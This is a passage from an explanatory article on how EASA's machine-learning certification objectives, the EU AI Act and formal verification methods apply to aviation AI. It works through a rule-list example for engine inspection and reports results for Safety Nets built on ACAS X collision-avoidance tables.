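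EASA concedes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks "without an unreasonable amount of training data". It bases this on a report it wrote in 2020 with Daedalean, a Swiss avionics company, before researchers had obtained useful bounds for large language models. The judgement still holds for a network trained from scratch on a modest data set. EASA also mentions compression as one way to get stronger bounds, and says that applicants might be able to rely on sharper ones in the foreseeable future.

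In the meantime, it says, applicants can obtain bounds during testing that do not depend on the model's complexity, provided they have a large test set in addition to the training data. The one authority that names generalisation bounds therefore already suggests the held-out bound, which a network of any size can meet. This removes most of the support LM-04 might have given to the fifth premise.

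Objective LM-14 is to verify the anticipated bounds on the test data. A test can reveal that one of a theorem's assumptions was false, though it cannot confirm the theorem. The ten-bit rule from the earlier example had a training error of 12% and a bound of 14.2%. Suppose it is wrong on 400 of 2,000 test cases. If its risk were 14.2% or less, the chance of 400 or more errors would be below one in a billion. The likely explanations are that the test cases come from a different population or that the developer did not fix her list of rules in advance.

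Passing the test is less informative when the bound is loose. A network with a bound of 80% will pass with almost any test result. The applicant also needs a second test set if she derived the bound from the first, because checking it against the same cases adds nothing. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) also warns against reusing a test set without careful controls.

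### How far EASA favours simple models

EASA comes closest to preferring simple models in objective LM-07-SL (SL stands for supervised learning, or learning from labelled examples). It requires applicants to balance bias against variance when choosing a family of models. Bias is the error caused by the family being too simple, and variance is how much the trained model changes from one sample to another. Applicants usually pick the model with the lowest error on validation data, which they set aside for tuning. EASA says they may choose a simpler model with higher bias if it meets the performance requirements, because simpler models are usually easier to train and explain and may generalise better.

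This permits a simple model without discouraging a complex one. The performance requirements come first, and generalisation is only one of the three reasons EASA gives for choosing simplicity.

LM-04 is only one objective in a series from LM-01 to LM-16. LM-10 requires tests of the trained model against its stated requirements. LM-12 requires the output to remain stable under ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout the operational design domain. LM-13 extends the tests to adverse conditions, inputs from outside the domain and inputs designed to cause errors. A bound on average error, however small, meets none of these three objectives. EASA does not currently accept systems that keep learning in service, so both the bound and the tests can refer to a fixed model.

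EASA (2024) managed a two-year research project that tried out several of the suggested methods. A consortium of Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the work on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft surfaces, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. *MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, summarises the results.

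They report that some bounds gave precise limits on the generalisation gap for moderately sized networks, but the bounds computed for deep networks were inconclusive. They also warn that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so an applicant who relies on them could be falsely reassured. They recommend adding statistical tests, simulations and an analysis of the errors themselves. Whether a damage detector with 95% accuracy is acceptable, for instance, depends on which damage is in the other 5%.

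### The rules now in preparation

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that work with little or no human supervision. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proposed issue also splits LM-04 in two. S-LM-06 covers what an applicant can establish in advance (a priori), and SU-LM-14, which also replaces LM-14, covers what the applicant can show afterwards (a posteriori).

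The a priori objective could give short models an advantage, because Christensen and colleagues think learning-theory bounds are still too loose for large networks to meet S-LM-06. The size of that advantage will depend on what EASA accepts as evidence. If it accepts the margin of a planned held-out test, which is known in advance, a network can satisfy the objective as easily as a rule list.

Binding rules are further off. EASA published its first draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

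The EU's AI Act does not require a generalisation bound or a particular class of models either. Its requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions, and make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output. An interpretable model may make the transparency requirement easier to meet, but the Act does not exclude networks. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The duties reach aviation indirectly, because Article 108 of the Act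 amends the EU's main aviation regulation. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act's requirements.

### Reading and checking a rule list

A rule list has advantages for certification that do not come from its generalisation bound. For example, a hypothetical tool uses a rule list to decide whether mechanics should inspect an aircraft engine. Its developer learned these five rules from maintenance records, and the tool follows the first one that applies.

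1. If there are metal chips in the oil, inspect.
2. If vibration is above the limit, inspect.
3. If a bird has struck the engine since the last inspection, inspect.
4. If the engine has run for less than 500 hours since its overhaul, do not inspect.
5. If the oil is hotter than 120°C, inspect.

Otherwise, do not inspect.

A reviewer can check each rule against the requirements. Suppose the specification demands an inspection for metal chips, high vibration, bird strikes and hot oil. Rules 1, 2, 3 and 5 each match one of these, but rule 4 matches none, so the reviewer asks what it is for. The default is already "do not inspect", so rule 4 changes the answer only for a recently overhauled engine with hot oil and none of the first three warning signs. For that engine, the tool skips the inspection that the specification requires for hot oil.

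The check works even if the reviewer misses this. Every engine, including kinds absent from the records, matches one of $2^5 = 32$ patterns of yes-or-no answers. A computer can compare the tool's answer with the specification for all 32 patterns, and exactly one fails. The result holds for any airline's engines and involves no probability $\delta$.

A test on held-out cases could easily have missed the fault. If one engine in 10,000 fits the failing pattern, a random test set of 2,000 engines contains none of them 82% of the time. The fault also adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the average error, so no realistic bound on the risk would reveal it.

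The reviewer can also prove monotonicity, which here means that a worse reading never changes the answer from "inspect" to "do not inspect". Oil temperature appears only in rule 5. If it rises past 120°C, either an earlier rule has already decided and the answer stays the same, or rule 5 now triggers an inspection. The answer is therefore monotone in oil temperature even though rule 4 violates the requirement on hot oil, so an assessor should check both properties.

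Deleting rule 4 repairs the list. The Occam bound applies to the edited list once the developer recomputes the training error, and a held-out bound is still valid if she makes the edit before looking at the test results.

For a linear score, checking monotonicity takes even less work, since the sign of each weight shows whether increasing that input raises or lowers the total. But a model with small, readable parts can still be hard to check. The ensemble from the earlier example has twenty trees with eight leaves each. Each set of input values lands in one leaf of every tree, so there are up to $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$, combinations of leaves, although many of them may be impossible.

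The specification also has to use terms from the model's inputs. A reviewer can check a rule about oil temperature because the tool receives the temperature. If the tool received photographs of the engine, nobody could write "metal chips in the oil" as a short condition on pixels. The developer would need another model to find the chips, and the list would be only as reliable as that model.

### Proofs about neural networks

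Most proofs about neural networks concern those with ReLU nodes. Such a node outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. If we fix which nodes are on, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But there can be too many on/off patterns to check each one. The rule list had only 32 patterns, while a network with 300 nodes has up to $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

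*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and four colleagues, presents a solver for this problem. To prove a property, the solver looks for an input that breaks it. It writes the network's calculations and the opposite of the property as constraints. If no input satisfies them all, the property holds everywhere in the region. The solver splits a node into its on and off cases only when it has to, which lets it rule out huge numbers of patterns at once. Katz and his colleagues used it to check ten safety properties of early collision-avoidance networks with 300 nodes each. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

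Faster methods give less exact answers. Abstract interpretation, for example, tracks a range of possible values through the network. Suppose two nodes both output the same number $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next node subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a method that tracks only each node's range gives a range from −1 to 1. It may therefore fail to prove a true property, but any property it does prove is true.

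Galibert and colleagues say that abstract interpretation can handle large models but loses precision. They found that most formal tools were still academic, though a few industrial products were starting to appear. Christensen and colleagues cite Diego Manzanas Lopez and colleagues' 2023 comparison of methods for collision avoidance, in which no tool was both complete (able to settle every question) and scalable.

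Most properties these tools can verify are local. A typical one is that no small change to a particular photograph alters the network's answer. Ten thousand such proofs cover the inputs close to ten thousand photographs and leave the rest of the input space unchecked. EASA expects formal methods to become a promising way to meet its robustness objective, but describes them as currently limited to local evaluations. Galibert and colleagues allow some exceptions for models with few inputs.

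A developer can often avoid the hard proof by building the property into the system. For example, placing rule 1 in front of a network guarantees an inspection whenever there are metal chips, however the network works, because the network handles only the remaining cases. The developer can also build in monotonicity. If every weight on the paths from oil temperature to the output of a ReLU network is zero or positive, a rise in temperature can never lower the output. The proof is the same for a network of any size. The restriction may reduce accuracy, which the developer can measure, and it does not make the network readable.

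### A network with a table of its errors

If a network has finitely many possible inputs, and the correct answer is known for each, a computer can try them all. Christensen and colleagues did this for two simplified versions of ACAS X, a new family of systems that advise pilots and drones on how to avoid other aircraft. The designers of ACAS X calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory, so engineers have trained networks to reproduce it in less space. However, a network that gets an entry wrong could send a pilot towards the other aircraft.

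A Safety Net combines a network with a lookup table that corrects its mistakes. Christensen and colleagues trained networks on every entry in the original table, ran them on the same entries, and stored the cases they got wrong in the lookup table with the correct advice. In service, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point, one of the combinations of values in the original table. It gives the stored advice if that point is in the lookup table and the network's answer otherwise. The combination therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point.

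The table shows their results for the horizontal system, which tells pilots which way to turn, and the vertical one, which tells them to climb or descend. A MiB is about a million bytes. The last row gives the size of a plain table that stores the advice for each grid point in one byte.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
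| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain table, for comparison | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Alone, the vertical networks would give wrong advice at about one grid point in 45. The lookup table corrects all these errors, and a larger table would do the same for a much worse network. The guarantee does not require the network to be small or sparse, or anyone to understand how the network works. It also doesn't depend on how often each situation occurs, so a change in air traffic cannot invalidate it.

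An assessor could repeat the whole check. At the speeds measured on the workstation used for training, running every grid point through the finished systems would take about 43 seconds for the horizontal system and 28 minutes for the vertical one, compared with 77 and 269 hours for training. She would need to repeat the check on the flight computer, because different hardware can round numbers differently.

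Christensen and colleagues argue that Safety Nets meet LM-04 with a gap of exactly zero, and that they would also meet SU-LM-14, the a posteriori objective in the new draft. This is their interpretation, not an EASA ruling. They trained and tested on the same data, whereas EASA says that the two sets should share no data points in safety-related applications. They justify this by arguing that once the training set contains every grid point, there is nothing left to generalise to. That is correct, but an applicant would have to persuade EASA to accept it.

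The claimed saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4,096 MiB or more that a table for ACAS X would need, but that figure is for a much larger system than the two they built. For those two, a plain table of advice would be smaller than the Safety Net and just as correct. They estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but a plain table could shrink to about 17 MiB, because four bits are enough to distinguish nine kinds of advice.

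They acknowledge the difference in scale. The horizontal system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A grid for the full drone version of ACAS X would have about 1.2 billion points in each part, compared with 53,792 here. A network might well save memory at that size, but they have not built one.

The guarantee also applies only at the grid points. If the 41 values for the other aircraft's direction are evenly spaced, they are nine degrees apart, and the system can round a direction by up to 4.5 degrees. An earlier Safety Net, which Mathieu Damour and colleagues described in 2021, used formal verification to cover the space between grid points too. They divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and stored the original advice for every box in which they couldn't prove that the network agreed with it. Their verification covered only one value of the time to closest approach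 and one speed for each aircraft.

The last condition is a complete specification. The Safety Net reproduces the original table, including any unsafe advice in it, so someone must separately establish that the table is safe. Most learned models have no such table. A hospital can list all 1,024 possible sets of answers to a score with ten yes-or-no questions and read off the prediction for each, but it has no table showing which of those patients will die.
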